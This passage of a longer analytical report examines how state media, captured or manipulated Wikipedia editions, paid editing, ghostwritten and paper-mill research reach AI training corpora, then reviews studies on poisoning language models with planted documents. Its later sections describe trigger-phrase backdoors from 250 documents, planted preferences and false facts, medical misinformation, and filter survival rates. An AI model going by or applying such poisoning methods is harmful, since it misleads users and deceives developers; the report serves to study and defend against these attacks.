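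The Uyghur figure is also based on only 166,000 pages, of which about 30,000 come from state media. One newsroom publishing 20 articles a day would produce 30,000 in about four years. The same output would make no visible difference in English.

The Chinese figure of 0.2% is far lower than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found by matching text. The corpora differ, and Li and colleagues counted only media outlets, not government websites. But much of the difference probably comes from the method. Counting by web address misses a Xinhua article on a biotech company's site and would miss a TASS article on a Pravda site. It also misses countries whose state media is mainly radio and television, and outlets that have since changed their address. The shares in the table are therefore best read as minimums for state-directed text.

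### Why the controlled share rose

Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. This sounds like a surge of propaganda, but most of the change comes from independent outlets disappearing from the crawl. Multiplying the percentages makes this clear:

| | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled state media, share of all English pages | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent state media, share of all English pages | 0.22% | 0.01% |

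Li and colleagues found two sudden jumps in the ratio of controlled to independent pages. In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent ones stayed about the same. In 2024 the number of independent pages fell to a fraction of what it had been, probably because independent publishers told crawlers not to collect their pages, while the number of controlled pages changed far less. Controlled outlets' share of the whole English corpus was higher in early 2017, at nearly 0.4%, than it is now.

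Many publishers live from subscriptions and advertising, so they have good reason to block crawlers. Some, including the *New York Times*, have sued AI companies for using their work. State-owned outlets have been under less financial pressure, as Waight and colleagues point out, and often have no paywall. When other publishers block crawlers to protect their own articles, state-controlled news becomes a larger proportion of what crawlers can collect, without any government having to act.

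The effect on models depends on which crawls a developer uses. Older crawls still contain the independent outlets' articles, so a corpus that goes back to 2013 has many of their reports on the events of 2015 but few on those of 2025. AI companies can also license news directly from publishers, which would restore some of the balance in commercial models but not in open models built from Common Crawl.

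Censorship has a similar effect, but a government intends it. Deleting a critical article raises the official share of what is left, even if officials write nothing new. This may be one reason official wording is so common in Chinese documents about political meetings, though the match rates can't separate the effect of deleting articles from that of publishing official text. Researchers can count the copies of a script in a corpus, but not the articles that censors removed before the crawler reached them.

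### The United States as the largest source

The United States has the most English state media pages, at 15.7 million. Russia has 8.3 million, Britain 6.4 million and China 2.4 million. These totals count a page again each time a new crawl captured it.

The number of American pages that count as controlled depends almost entirely on how one agency is classified. In 2025 the State Media Monitor database moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, from independent to controlled. Under the new label, 58.3% of the American pages, or about 9.2 million, come from a controlled outlet, which is more than Russia has. Under the 2024 labels, none of those pages would count as controlled.

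Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, so a Voice of America report from 2014 counts as controlled because of what happened to the agency eleven years later. The controlled share still rises from 33% to 82% with the 2022 labels, so this choice doesn't explain the overall trend. But it makes comparisons between countries unreliable, and anyone who quotes the American total should say which year's labels it uses.

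One country's outlets can publish far more on a subject than another's. Li and colleagues compared 215,984 English articles from controlled Russian outlets with 4,066 from Ukrainian ones, using software to extract factual statements and group them by topic. On most topics connected with Crimea, Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the statements. The Russian outlets wrote that the peninsula "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia annexed it. A model's training text on Crimea also includes private newspapers, encyclopedias and reports from other governments, so it is far less one-sided than this sample.

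### Covert government posting

Governments also pose as private citizens online, and neither kind of count would catch much of what they write that way. King, Pan and Roberts estimated in 2017 that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year, mostly to distract readers rather than to argue with them. Stukal and colleagues (2022) studied pro-government bots that work against the opposition on Russian Twitter. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military used fake accounts during the pandemic to disparage China's Sinovac vaccine in the Philippines. Nobody knows how much of this text is in training corpora. Many social networks restrict crawlers, which would keep a lot of it out, but readers' comments on ordinary websites mostly survive text extraction. To measure it, researchers would need to search a corpus for posts that a government is known to have written,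 such as the leaked ones that King, Pan and Roberts studied. Short posts in everyday language would be much harder to match than a script that 30 newspapers printed on the same day.

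## How have organised groups shaped Wikipedia and the research literature?

Someone who rewrites a Wikipedia article, or drafts a paper for a professor to sign, uses a reputation that other people built, whereas a government employee who posts as a private citizen starts with none. Readers trust the article or paper, and other writers copy and cite it.

AI developers also value Wikipedia and research papers. *OLMo* (2024), the report on the Allen Institute's first open model, lists 57 billion tokens of research papers and 3.7 billion of Wikipedia in its corpus, compared with 2,180 billion from Common Crawl. For the next model, the developers wanted a smaller mix of better text, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes how they added more academic and encyclopedic material to that mix.

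Wikipedia also influences which other web pages enter the training data. *Dolma* (2024) summarises what Meta disclosed about training LLaMA, its 2023 model. Meta trained on Wikipedia and books twice and on everything else once. It filtered web pages by how closely their wording resembled Wikipedia's, and also used a classifier to recognise pages like those Wikipedia cites. An editor who adds a link to an article therefore influences that classifier very slightly. The links to the Pravda network would hardly have affected it, since Wikipedia has many millions of references.

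### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition of Wikipedia. They filled it with far-right bias and some falsehoods, and blocked editors who objected. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, give the example of the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that governed Croatia as a Nazi puppet state. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave the low death tolls of known deniers the same weight as historians' figures.

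The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* also reports that the group claimed Hitler attacked Poland because Poles had committed genocide against Germans, and tried to work theories such as "de-Croatisation" into hundreds of articles. Croatian Wikipedia has about 213,000 articles, so even 900 affected articles would be less than half a percent. A random sample of articles would probably have looked fine, but a reader interested in the Second World War would have found the distortions quickly.

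These examples come from an assessment that the Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, published in June 2021. Smallbones (2021), in *Croatian Wikipedia*, reports that the assessment's anonymous author was an outside expert on disinformation and a native speaker of the language. The assessment describes the group as apparently made up of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". Nothing in these accounts suggests that a government paid or directed the group, whose main resource was its control of the site.

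Three kinds of special rights made that control possible. Administrators can delete or lock pages and block users. Bureaucrats appoint and remove administrators. Checkusers can see the internet addresses behind accounts, which helps them catch sockpuppets, the accounts one person uses to pose as several people. A group with all three can promote its friends, block its critics and protect its own sockpuppets.

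Kharazian and her colleagues reconstructed the takeover from 15 interviews, mostly with editors of the Croatian and Serbian editions and people who work across Wikipedia. According to *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, the founding editors became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and one of their successors became almost the only active bureaucrat. A second administrator organised his allies through private channels on Discord and Telegram. He installed friendly administrators and two checkusers, one of whom later fabricated technical data to try to clear himself. Part of this account comes from a founder of the Serbian edition, who observed the Croatian edition from outside.

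The Serbian edition had as many readers as the Croatian one and plenty of nationalist disputes, but it avoided a takeover. Its founder had initially offered administrator rights to anyone who stayed and edited for a month, and bureaucrat rights after two months. As a result, many editors had the power to resist a takeover. Kharazian and her colleagues blame the Croatian capture on three conditions together: the edition was worth capturing, newcomers could rarely rise to senior positions, and its leaders relied on personal ties instead of formal rules. A comparison of two editions can't show which of these mattered most. The Foundation's assessment also pointed to possible far-right editing in the Serbian edition.

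According to Smallbones, editors had complained about administrators' behaviour since about 2007, and journalists had written about the edition since 2010. In 2013 a Facebook page began collecting its worst articles. The leading administrator, known as Kubura, lost his position only in November 2020, after an investigation into his sockpuppets. The Record credits the Foundation with banning him, but Smallbones attributes the ban to a public discussion among volunteers from across Wikipedia. The Foundation began planning its assessment during that discussion, and later admitted that it had not adequately understood the risks.

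LLaMA may have learned from the distorted articles. Its training data included Croatian Wikipedia, which appears as "hr" in the list of 20 languages that *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) quotes from Meta. But Meta used copies from June to August 2022, at least 18 months after Kubura's ban, and volunteers had been rewriting articles in the meantime, so the list doesn't show whether any particular falsehood was still in the edition.

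Google's multilingual BERT, an older model released in November 2018, is a better candidate. It learned by filling in missing words in text from the Wikipedia editions of about a hundred languages, including Croatian. The group fully controlled the Croatian edition at the time, and the Jasenovac article still called the place a labour camp. Google almost certainly trained the model on some of the group's text, although this is inferred from the dates and not from a search of the data. BERT is much smaller and simpler than a modern chatbot.

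### Bans in the Chinese, Arabic and Persian editions

In two other cases the Foundation itself banned groups of editors, and people still dispute what it proved. On 13 September 2021 it permanently banned seven users of Chinese Wikipedia, removed the special rights of another 12 and warned 12 more. *News and notes* (2021), in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper The Signpost, says these actions followed a year-long investigation of Wikimedians of Mainland China, a club the Foundation did not recognise. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2021), the club had almost 300 members, even though China had blocked Wikipedia in 2019.

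The Foundation accused members of privately organising votes to get their candidates elected as administrators. It also said the infiltration had led to physical harm to some users. Two months earlier, Hong Kong Free Press had reported that a member of the club's chat group suggested reporting Hong Kong editors to the national security police.

The club replied that the accusations lacked evidence, that its members had no chance to answer them, and that some accusers might have political motives. Outsiders can't judge the dispute well because the Foundation did not publish its evidence.

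Maggie Dennis, the Foundation vice president who announced the bans, told Fast Company Middle East that there was no evidence that the Chinese government had backed the banned editors. The magazine's interviews suggest more personal motives. The editors liked defending Beijing's point of view and having influence over the site, and a pro-China stance made it easier to avoid the authorities' attention.

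The accusations are about elections and threats, not changes to articles, which is the most important gap for studying training text. Administrators who favour Beijing may well have affected articles on Hong Kong, where editors were already fighting over current events, but nobody can search a corpus for those changes without a list of them.

The Foundation's second set of bans, on 6 December 2022, covered 16 users. Ten worked on the Arabic edition, seven of them as administrators, and the other six worked on the Persian edition. The Foundation said it had confirmed that users with "close connections with external parties" were making coordinated edits to advance those parties' aims, but it didn't name the parties.

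A month later, two campaign groups said the Saudi government was involved. They were SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, and DAWN, which the journalist Jamal Khashoggi co-founded before Saudi agents murdered him in 2018. DAWN's *Saudi Arabia* (2023) said, citing unnamed sources close to Wikipedia, that the government had recruited the administrators as agents.

The Foundation replied that its investigation had not found that the Saudi government "infiltrated" Wikipedia. It also pointed out errors in the groups' announcement, such as the claim that all 16 users were in Saudi Arabia. DAWN later put the number at nine or more, including all seven administrators. Kolbe and JPxG (2023), in *Coverage of 2022 bans reveals editors serving long sentences in Saudi Arabia*, note that the denial is hard to reconcile with the Foundation's earlier statement. The Foundation has not said who the external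 parties were if they had nothing to do with the Saudi government. The investigation grew out of outside experts' concerns about the Persian edition, where critics had accused Iran's government of manipulating articles.

DAWN supported its case with examples of the banned administrators' edits. One edit made the description of Khashoggi's detention by the Saudi government considerably milder. This is stronger evidence than the other examples, which include a profile of a Saudi minister and an article about The Line, a city the crown prince plans to build. An unpaid enthusiast might easily write either of those. The examples are consistent with the accusation, but they don't show who, if anyone, directed the edits.

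The Wikimedia Foundation's bans removed seven of Arabic Wikipedia's 26 administrators. The edition's editors then voted 38 to 2 for a statement that condemned both attempts to manipulate content and the Foundation's use of secret evidence. The bans were meant to protect the edition, but they also left fewer administrators to catch later manipulation.

The groups' announcement also revealed that two Saudi volunteers, Osama Khalid and Ziyad Alsufyani, were in prison, serving sentences of 32 and eight years. The Foundation says their 2020 arrests were unrelated to the bans. DAWN's sources say the government prosecuted them for adding information about the persecution of political activists. If so, other Saudi editors have a strong reason to avoid the subject.

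Researchers have also looked for state influence without the Foundation's private data. For *Information Warfare and Wikipedia* (2022), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, started with 86 banned editors of the article on the Russo-Ukrainian war. It looked at which other pages they had edited, whether they had cited state-affiliated websites, and whether the links they added suggested coordination. This method can find suspicious accounts, but two people who hold the same opinion will often cite the same sites, and Wikipedia bans people for many reasons besides working for a government.

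Meta's list for LLaMA contains only languages in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, so its Wikipedia data did not include these three editions. Other developers do train on them, so any text that the banned editors left behind has probably reached some models, although no one has shown this for a particular passage.

### Paid editing

Companies also edit Wikipedia for money. The site allows this, but since 2014 its terms of use have required paid editors to disclose who is paying them. The Wikimedia Foundation introduced that rule after volunteers exposed Wiki-PR, an American firm that sold Wikipedia articles to businesses. In 2013 they traced a group of sockpuppets, accounts that conceal who runs them, to the firm, and Wikipedia blocked more than 250 accounts.

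In 2015, Wikipedia volunteers uncovered a larger network, which they called Orangemoody after the first account they identified. Its operators contacted businesses and individuals whose draft articles Wikipedia had rejected, and offered to get the drafts published for a fee. Some customers then had to keep paying to "protect" their article. Volunteers compared the accounts' behaviour and technical data, then blocked 381 accounts and deleted 210 articles. The known activity lasted only a few months, although the operators had probably started earlier. The network was organised and covert, but its operators sold publicity to anyone who would pay and had no cause of their own.

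The most recent case involves a much more prominent firm, the London public-relations company Portland Communications. In January 2026 Wilmot reported for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, that Portland had used middlemen to change its clients' Wikipedia articles without disclosing the payment. She describes the investigation in *To put it simply, it's hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia*. Briefly's *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages* dates the alleged edits to between 2016 and 2024, and says that a business called Web3 Consulting made many of those up to 2021. It also includes Portland's denial.

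One of the clients was Qatar. According to The Jerusalem Post, Portland won a contract from the country in 2013, as the coming football World Cup drew attention to its human rights record. Another was AGRA, a Gates Foundation-backed organisation that promotes industrial farming methods in Africa. U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns against the food and chemical industries, says in *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism* that the consultants removed criticism and independent evaluations of AGRA's performance. The Bureau identified a network of 26 sockpuppets, which Wikipedia had banned on suspicion of paid editing. Editors restored the removed text after the violations came to light.

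Removing criticism is harder to detect in a corpus than adding praise, because corpus searches and memorisation tests can't find a missing sentence. Wikipedia's public edit history records deletions, so someone could compare the version in a given corpus with the version before the edits. None of these accounts of the Portland case reports such a comparison, so it is again an inference that the altered versions reached a corpus. English Wikipedia is in most documented corpora, and any edit that stood for several years would be in the copies developers downloaded during that time.

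### Research papers with hidden sponsors

Companies were influencing the research literature long before Wikipedia existed. American tobacco companies set up a joint research committee in 1954, soon after studies linked smoking to lung cancer, and funded research for more than four decades. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release millions of internal documents, now in a public archive at the University of California, San Francisco. The documents show that industry lawyers helped choose some of the projects to produce evidence and friendly expert witnesses for court.

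In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Barnes and Bero examined 106 reviews. Thirty-nine concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of those. The companies may have chosen scientists who already doubted the danger rather than changed anyone's mind. Either way, readers of the journals, and models trained on them, would be exposed to more doubt than independent scientists alone had expressed.

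Ghostwriting hides a company's role more completely. The drug company Wyeth, which sold hormone pills to women after menopause, hired a firm called DesignWrite to produce articles about the pills. Fugh-Berman's *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (2010) uses court documents to show how DesignWrite planned and drafted an article, Wyeth commented on it, and an academic then agreed to appear as the author. The *New York Times* counted 26 such papers from 1998 to 2005. The papers emphasised the pills' benefits and played down the risks, even after a large trial stopped early in 2002 because women who took a combined hormone pill had more breast cancer, heart disease and strokes. The documents became public in 2009 because women who had developed breast cancer sued Wyeth.

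Lawsuits also exposed the best-documented recent case. In 2000, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a safety review of glyphosate, the weedkiller that Monsanto sold as Roundup. The review concluded that Roundup posed no health risk under present and expected conditions of use. Kaurov and Oreskes write in Undark (2025) that the three authors disclosed no conflicts of interest.

In 2017, people who believed that glyphosate had given them cancer obtained Monsanto's internal emails. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) quotes one in which an employee discussed producing a new paper cheaply. Monsanto would do the writing, and outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that the company had "handled" the 2000 review this way.

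The email is strong evidence because its author was writing to colleagues and had no obvious reason to invent the story, but it does not show which sentences Monsanto wrote. Christopher Borgert, a toxicologist who opposes the retraction, told Undark (2026) that he did not know whether the company had written parts of the review. He said he would expect it to have given the authors written summaries of its studies, and that people who knew Williams doubted anyone could put words in his mouth. *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, July 2026) called for the journal to reverse its decision. Part of this dispute is about when help with a draft becomes ghostwriting, but a reader in 2000 would surely have wanted to know that the manufacturer had written some of a review that defended its product.

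The retraction also does not prove that glyphosate causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as probably carcinogenic in 2015, while American and European regulators have concluded that it is unlikely to cause cancer. They have many other studies to draw on, though Monsanto may have influenced some of those too. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports an investigation into two more papers whose authors appear in the company's documents.

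### How far the glyphosate review spread

Kaurov, a researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, and Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, traced what became of the review in *The afterlife of a ghost-written paper* (2025). The review is among the most-cited 0.1% of academic papers on glyphosate, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*. Later papers, government documents and Wikipedia articles cited it, mostly without a warning, even after 2017, according to an extract from the study's summary in Nestle (2025).

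This matters for training because each citation adds new text. A scientist who writes that glyphosate is safe and cites the 2000 review has restated Monsanto's conclusion in new words, under an honest author's name. Deduplication would leave a thousand such papers in place, and a model would be trained on them as if they were a thousand independent opinions, which is also how they would look to a hurried reader. The scientists may have read other evidence too, so counting citations can exaggerate how much of the consensus depends on one paper.

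None of these sources reports finding the review's full text in a training corpus. The review appeared in a subscription journal, and many corpora contain only the summaries of such papers. Freely available text that cites the review, including government reports and Wikipedia articles, is much more likely to be in the data, so models have probably been trained on the review's conclusion, even if not on its full text.

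Language models are less likely to have trained on the retraction. The journal withdrew the review in late 2025, but *OLMo* came out in February 2024 and Olmo 3's web text ends in December 2024. Both corpora could contain news reports on the ghostwriting from 2017 onwards, but not the retraction notice. Newer corpora can contain the notice, but it is one short document among decades of citations to the review.

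### Paper mills

Paper mills are businesses that produce scientific papers, often with invented or copied data, and sell places on the author list. Their customers are usually researchers or doctors who need publications for a promotion. The mills are organised, well funded and secretive, but they don't care what readers believe about, for example, a gene's role in a cancer, because the paper has served its purpose once a journal accepts it.

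In *The Entities Enabling Scientific Fraud at Scale Are Large, Resilient, and Growing Rapidly* (2025), Richardson, Hong and colleagues estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles doubles every 1.5 years. Retractions double every 3.3 years, and scientific papers as a whole about every 15. If each rate held for ten years, the growth would be:

| | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
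|---|---|---|
| Suspected paper-mill articles | 1.5 years | about 100 times |
| Retractions | 3.3 years | about 8 times |
| All scientific papers | 15 years | about 1.6 times |

Growth this fast can't last long, and part of it may come from investigators getting better at spotting fakes. Still, retractions are not keeping up. The study counted papers in the scientific literature, not in training corpora, so the number of fakes that models have been trained on is unknown. Corpora that include journal articles in bulk will contain some of them, because quality filters don't check facts.

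Paper mills probably do a different kind of damage from a campaign such as Monsanto's, which sought one conclusion. The mills' papers cover thousands of unrelated subjects, so they have no common message for a model to absorb. But their invented findings are probably skewed towards positive results, because journals prefer those and a mill that wants quick acceptance has good reason to supply them. A model could learn that many genes and drugs have effects that nobody has observed.

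### How well volunteers and journals correct the text

Wilmot, who exposed the Portland edits, also defends Wikipedia. She complained that Elon Musk had used her investigation for his own purposes, and replied that it is hard to publish misinformation on the site. The paid-editing cases partly support her. Volunteers found Orangemoody's accounts themselves, and had already banned the network that Wilmot connected to Portland. Every change to Wikipedia is public and anyone can reverse it, unlike changes to a newspaper or journal.

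Wikipedia's defence against manipulation depends on the number of volunteers. According to Undark (2021), the English edition had more than 120,000 editors in August 2021, while the Croatian edition averaged 181 active editors a month. The two counts may define an editor differently, but that could not explain such a large gap. A volunteer who fought climate change denial across several editions told Kharazian and her colleagues that Wikipedia has "really good mechanisms to deal with disinformation", but that they need a lot of editors. Little-read articles in the English edition have the same weakness as small editions.

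About 13 years passed between the first complaints about Croatian Wikipedia and Kubura's ban. The Foundation's assessment warned that nationalists could retake the edition and proposed merging it with the Serbo-Croatian one so that more people with different views would check each other's work.

Journals were no faster to act. The glyphosate review had been in print for 17 years when the emails became public, and the journal took another eight to retract it. According to Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, Kaurov had formally requested the retraction. Peer reviewers did not catch the company's role, which is unsurprising because they judge the manuscript and have no access to a company's emails. In all three industry cases, the decisive evidence came from lawsuits, so companies that nobody has sued may have done the same without leaving a public record.

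Even when an article is corrected quickly, old crawls still contain the earlier text, so a corpus may include both versions. Deduplication doesn't reliably solve this. If two versions differ by only a few words, such as "labor camp" and "extermination camp", the software will probably treat them as near-copies and keep one, regardless of which is true.

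## How much planted text does it take to change a model?

An old version of a Wikipedia article or a retracted review is a tiny part of a corpus of trillions of words and may have no noticeable effect on a model. To find out how much text it takes to change a model, researchers train models that differ only in the planted text. The amounts that worked range from 250 documents to a larger share of the corpus than Wikipedia usually makes up, depending mainly on what the planted text was meant to make the model do.

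### A secret phrase and 250 documents

The best-known result comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more ordinary text, up to 260 billion tokens for the largest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each corpus.

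These documents taught the models a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger phrase is present. In this case, the behaviour was producing gibberish. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. An increase of 50 meant visibly damaged text. With 250 documents, the increase passed 200 in models of every size tested, while 100 documents were not enough for any of them.

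The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the corpus for the largest. The backdoor was not much weaker in the largest model, as it should have been if the share of the corpus had determined success. Halving or doubling the ordinary text for the two smaller model sizes also made little difference.

The number of documents also predicted success for a different backdoor, which made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. This backdoor faded slowly when the researchers continued training on ordinary text alone. They acknowledge that they did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic assistant training.

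### Why 250 articles are not enough to change an opinion

A trigger phrase has no competition. Suppose that a model's answers exactly followed the frequencies in its corpus. The probability that it gives the planted answer to a question would then be

k / (k + m)

where k is the number of planted passages that answer the question and m is the number of other passages that answer it differently. Ordinary pages don't contain the trigger, so m is zero and the fraction is 1 however large the corpus grows. The planted documents only have to be numerous enough for the model to learn the pattern at all.

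For a question such as who started a war, m, the number of other articles on the subject, may be in the hundreds of thousands, and it usually grows with the corpus. With 250 planted articles and 100,000 others, the planted fraction is about 0.25%. The formula simplifies real training, because models also generalise from related text and learn some passages better than others. But it shows how a fixed number of documents can be more than enough to create a backdoor yet have almost no effect on a model's opinion.

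Clock Tower X already has 294 pages in Common Crawl, which is more than the 250 documents, but that is no reason to expect the next chatbots to adopt Israel's account of the war in Gaza.

DFRLab nevertheless relied on the 250-document result in its prediction about Pravda. Other writers have overstated the result. The headline of Nolan's 2025 Fortune article, *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI*, extends it to the largest models, though the study tested no model above 13 billion parameters. In a University of Southampton blog post, *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, Sackley writes of poisoned data that "You can't filter them out later", although further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor.

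In its summary of the experiment, Anthropic describes the gibberish as low-stakes behaviour and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. It also points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the corpus, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The researchers avoided this difficulty by putting the documents straight into the training data. Otherwise, filters that remove unpredictable text might well have caught the pages of random tokens.

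### Planted preferences and false facts

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested a method closer to propaganda, which has no trigger and affects anyone who asks about the subject. They planted 50 product preferences, such as HP printers over Epson ones, and 50 false comparisons, such as Europe being larger than Africa. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from planted dialogues. They then trained all the models to act as assistants, using none of the planted text.

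The planted answers still had an effect afterwards. On questions that were not in the planted text, the models favoured the planted side more often than models trained without that text. The largest model's output included a claim that Texas was slightly smaller than California, with invented areas for both.

Assistant training did remove one of the other planted behaviours. A backdoor intended to make the models comply with harmful requests had no consistent effect on their safety afterwards, although its trigger still made their answers less coherent. A backdoor that made the models produce gibberish survived even when the planted text was only 0.001% of tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested amounts below 0.1% only for that backdoor, so their result for preferences and false facts applies at 0.1%.

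In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, a share of 0.1% would be 5.9 billion tokens, about two and a half times as much text as Wikipedia and Wikibooks contribute to that corpus. At 1,000 tokens an article, that would be almost six million articles, more than CheckFirst counted for the Pravda network in all its languages.

Zhang and colleagues consider altering 0.1% of the training data practical because of an earlier estimate that someone could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the copies that developers download. They put Wikipedia at 4.3% of the data for the first OLMo model, so the attack would affect almost 0.3% of that data. The 4.3% looks like a mistake, since the developers' published token counts put Wikipedia's share below 0.2%. At that share, the same attack would affect about 0.01% of the data, a tenth of the amount used in the experiment. It could reach 0.1% only if Wikipedia made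 up a larger share of the data, such as the roughly 1.8% in K2-V2.

The dose for each claim, however, was probably much lower than 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues apparently planted all 100 comparisons in the same models, since they released too few models for each comparison to have had its own. Each comparison would then have made up about 0.001% of the tokens, or roughly a million. If a corpus 50 times larger needs 50 times as much planted text, it would need about 50 million tokens per comparison, far more than the 420,000 tokens of gibberish. If the number of tokens is what matters, it would still need only about a million, which is much closer to 420,000.

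### Medical misinformation

Medicine is a harder target than printers because an established literature contradicts the planted text. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary, describes a *Nature Medicine* study by Alber, Yang and colleagues. They put false medical information into the Pile, an older public corpus, and examined how it affected models.

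In a study by researchers at NYU Langone, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm, according to the hospital. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that this amounted to 2,000 articles, or a million tokens out of 100 billion, and led to 4.8% more harmful content. In another part of the study, which covered 60 medical topics, the researchers replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text on a topic. TechSpot reports that the damage spread to topics they had not targeted.

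This is the best evidence that a few thousand articles can affect a model even where much other text exists. But the effect was modest, and the planted text was a much larger share of the text on its subject than of the whole corpus. If 0.02% of a corpus concerned the targeted subject, planted text making up 0.001% of the corpus would be a twentieth of the training text on that subject.

Popular medical benchmarks, the standard tests for such models, did not detect the damage. A model can apparently give worse advice while keeping its benchmark scores, so a developer who checks only those scores could release it without noticing the problem.

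### How much planted text gets past the filters?

Alber, Zhang, Souly and their colleagues all started with the planted text already in the corpus. Graf and colleagues studied how likely such text is to get into a corpus, using readers' comments as the example. They worked with pages from a recent Common Crawl release rather than posting on real sites. They replaced the existing comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the steps that produced Olmo 3's corpus.

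Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments. The pages then had to pass rules on length, symbols and repetition (28.8% passed), an English-language filter (40.4% of the rest) and a quality filter (47.1% of what remained), so 5.5% got through all three. Multiplying the stages gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13% of crawled pages. Ordinary comments did slightly better than planted ones at the filtering stage, at 7.2%, a difference the researchers do not consider significant. Having an AI model revise the comments over several rounds didn't noticeably improve their survival.

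Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%). The comparison shows how much of the web lets strangers add text, but it is a poor guide to what an attacker would achieve, because it assumes a planted comment on every page with a comment section, which would mean more than 70 million pages in one monthly crawl. The percentages also have different bases, since 0.13% is a share of pages before filtering and 0.067% is a share of the documents left afterwards.

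The first factor is also generous, because only 23% of the pages in the researchers' larger count of pages with comments accepted posts from people without an account. Counting only those pages reduces the 0.13% to about 0.03%, although some attackers would create accounts. The test also removed only duplicates of whole documents. It left out Olmo 3's last deduplication step, which removes repeated passages and might delete a comment posted thousands of times in identical words.

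On these figures, a backdoor looks much easier to plant than a change of opinion. A comment on a page that accepts it has about a 4% chance of reaching the corpus. Getting 250 comments into the corpus for a backdoor would therefore take about 6,300 posts. For a change of opinion, supplying 0.001% of Olmo 3's training tokens would take about 1.2 million surviving comments of 50 tokens each, or some 30 million posts.

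Some developers use software to rephrase web text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rephrasing preserved the gibberish backdoor in only 1.2% of documents, but a claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Plain assertions are therefore harder to remove than backdoors, even though a backdoor takes fewer documents to plant.

### What remains after assistant training

Graf and colleagues then trained models on text planted to favour Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. Planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens.

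The researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to two versions of a sentence that differed only in which company they favoured. Models trained without planted text had hardly any preference, favouring the planted company 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to this rate. The token counts follow from the model sizes and doses.

| Parameters | Planted share of tokens | Planted tokens, approximate | Added in base model | Added after assistant training |
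|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 709 million | 0.1% | 28 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 | 3.3 |
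| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after assistant training, while the two largest kept less than 15%. At the lower doses, the largest model kept 18% to 21%. The effect that remained in the largest model was about the same size at all three doses, though the highest dose was a hundred times the lowest. Each pair of companies had only 20 test questions, so effects of two or three points may be partly noise.

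The format of the planted text also mattered. The results in the table come from text laid out as a chat between a user and an assistant, which few real comments resemble. Questions and answers without labels, the most natural format, worked nearly as well on the base models. After assistant training, they had essentially no effect, adding 0.1 points in the 709-million-parameter model and subtracting 0.3 in the largest.

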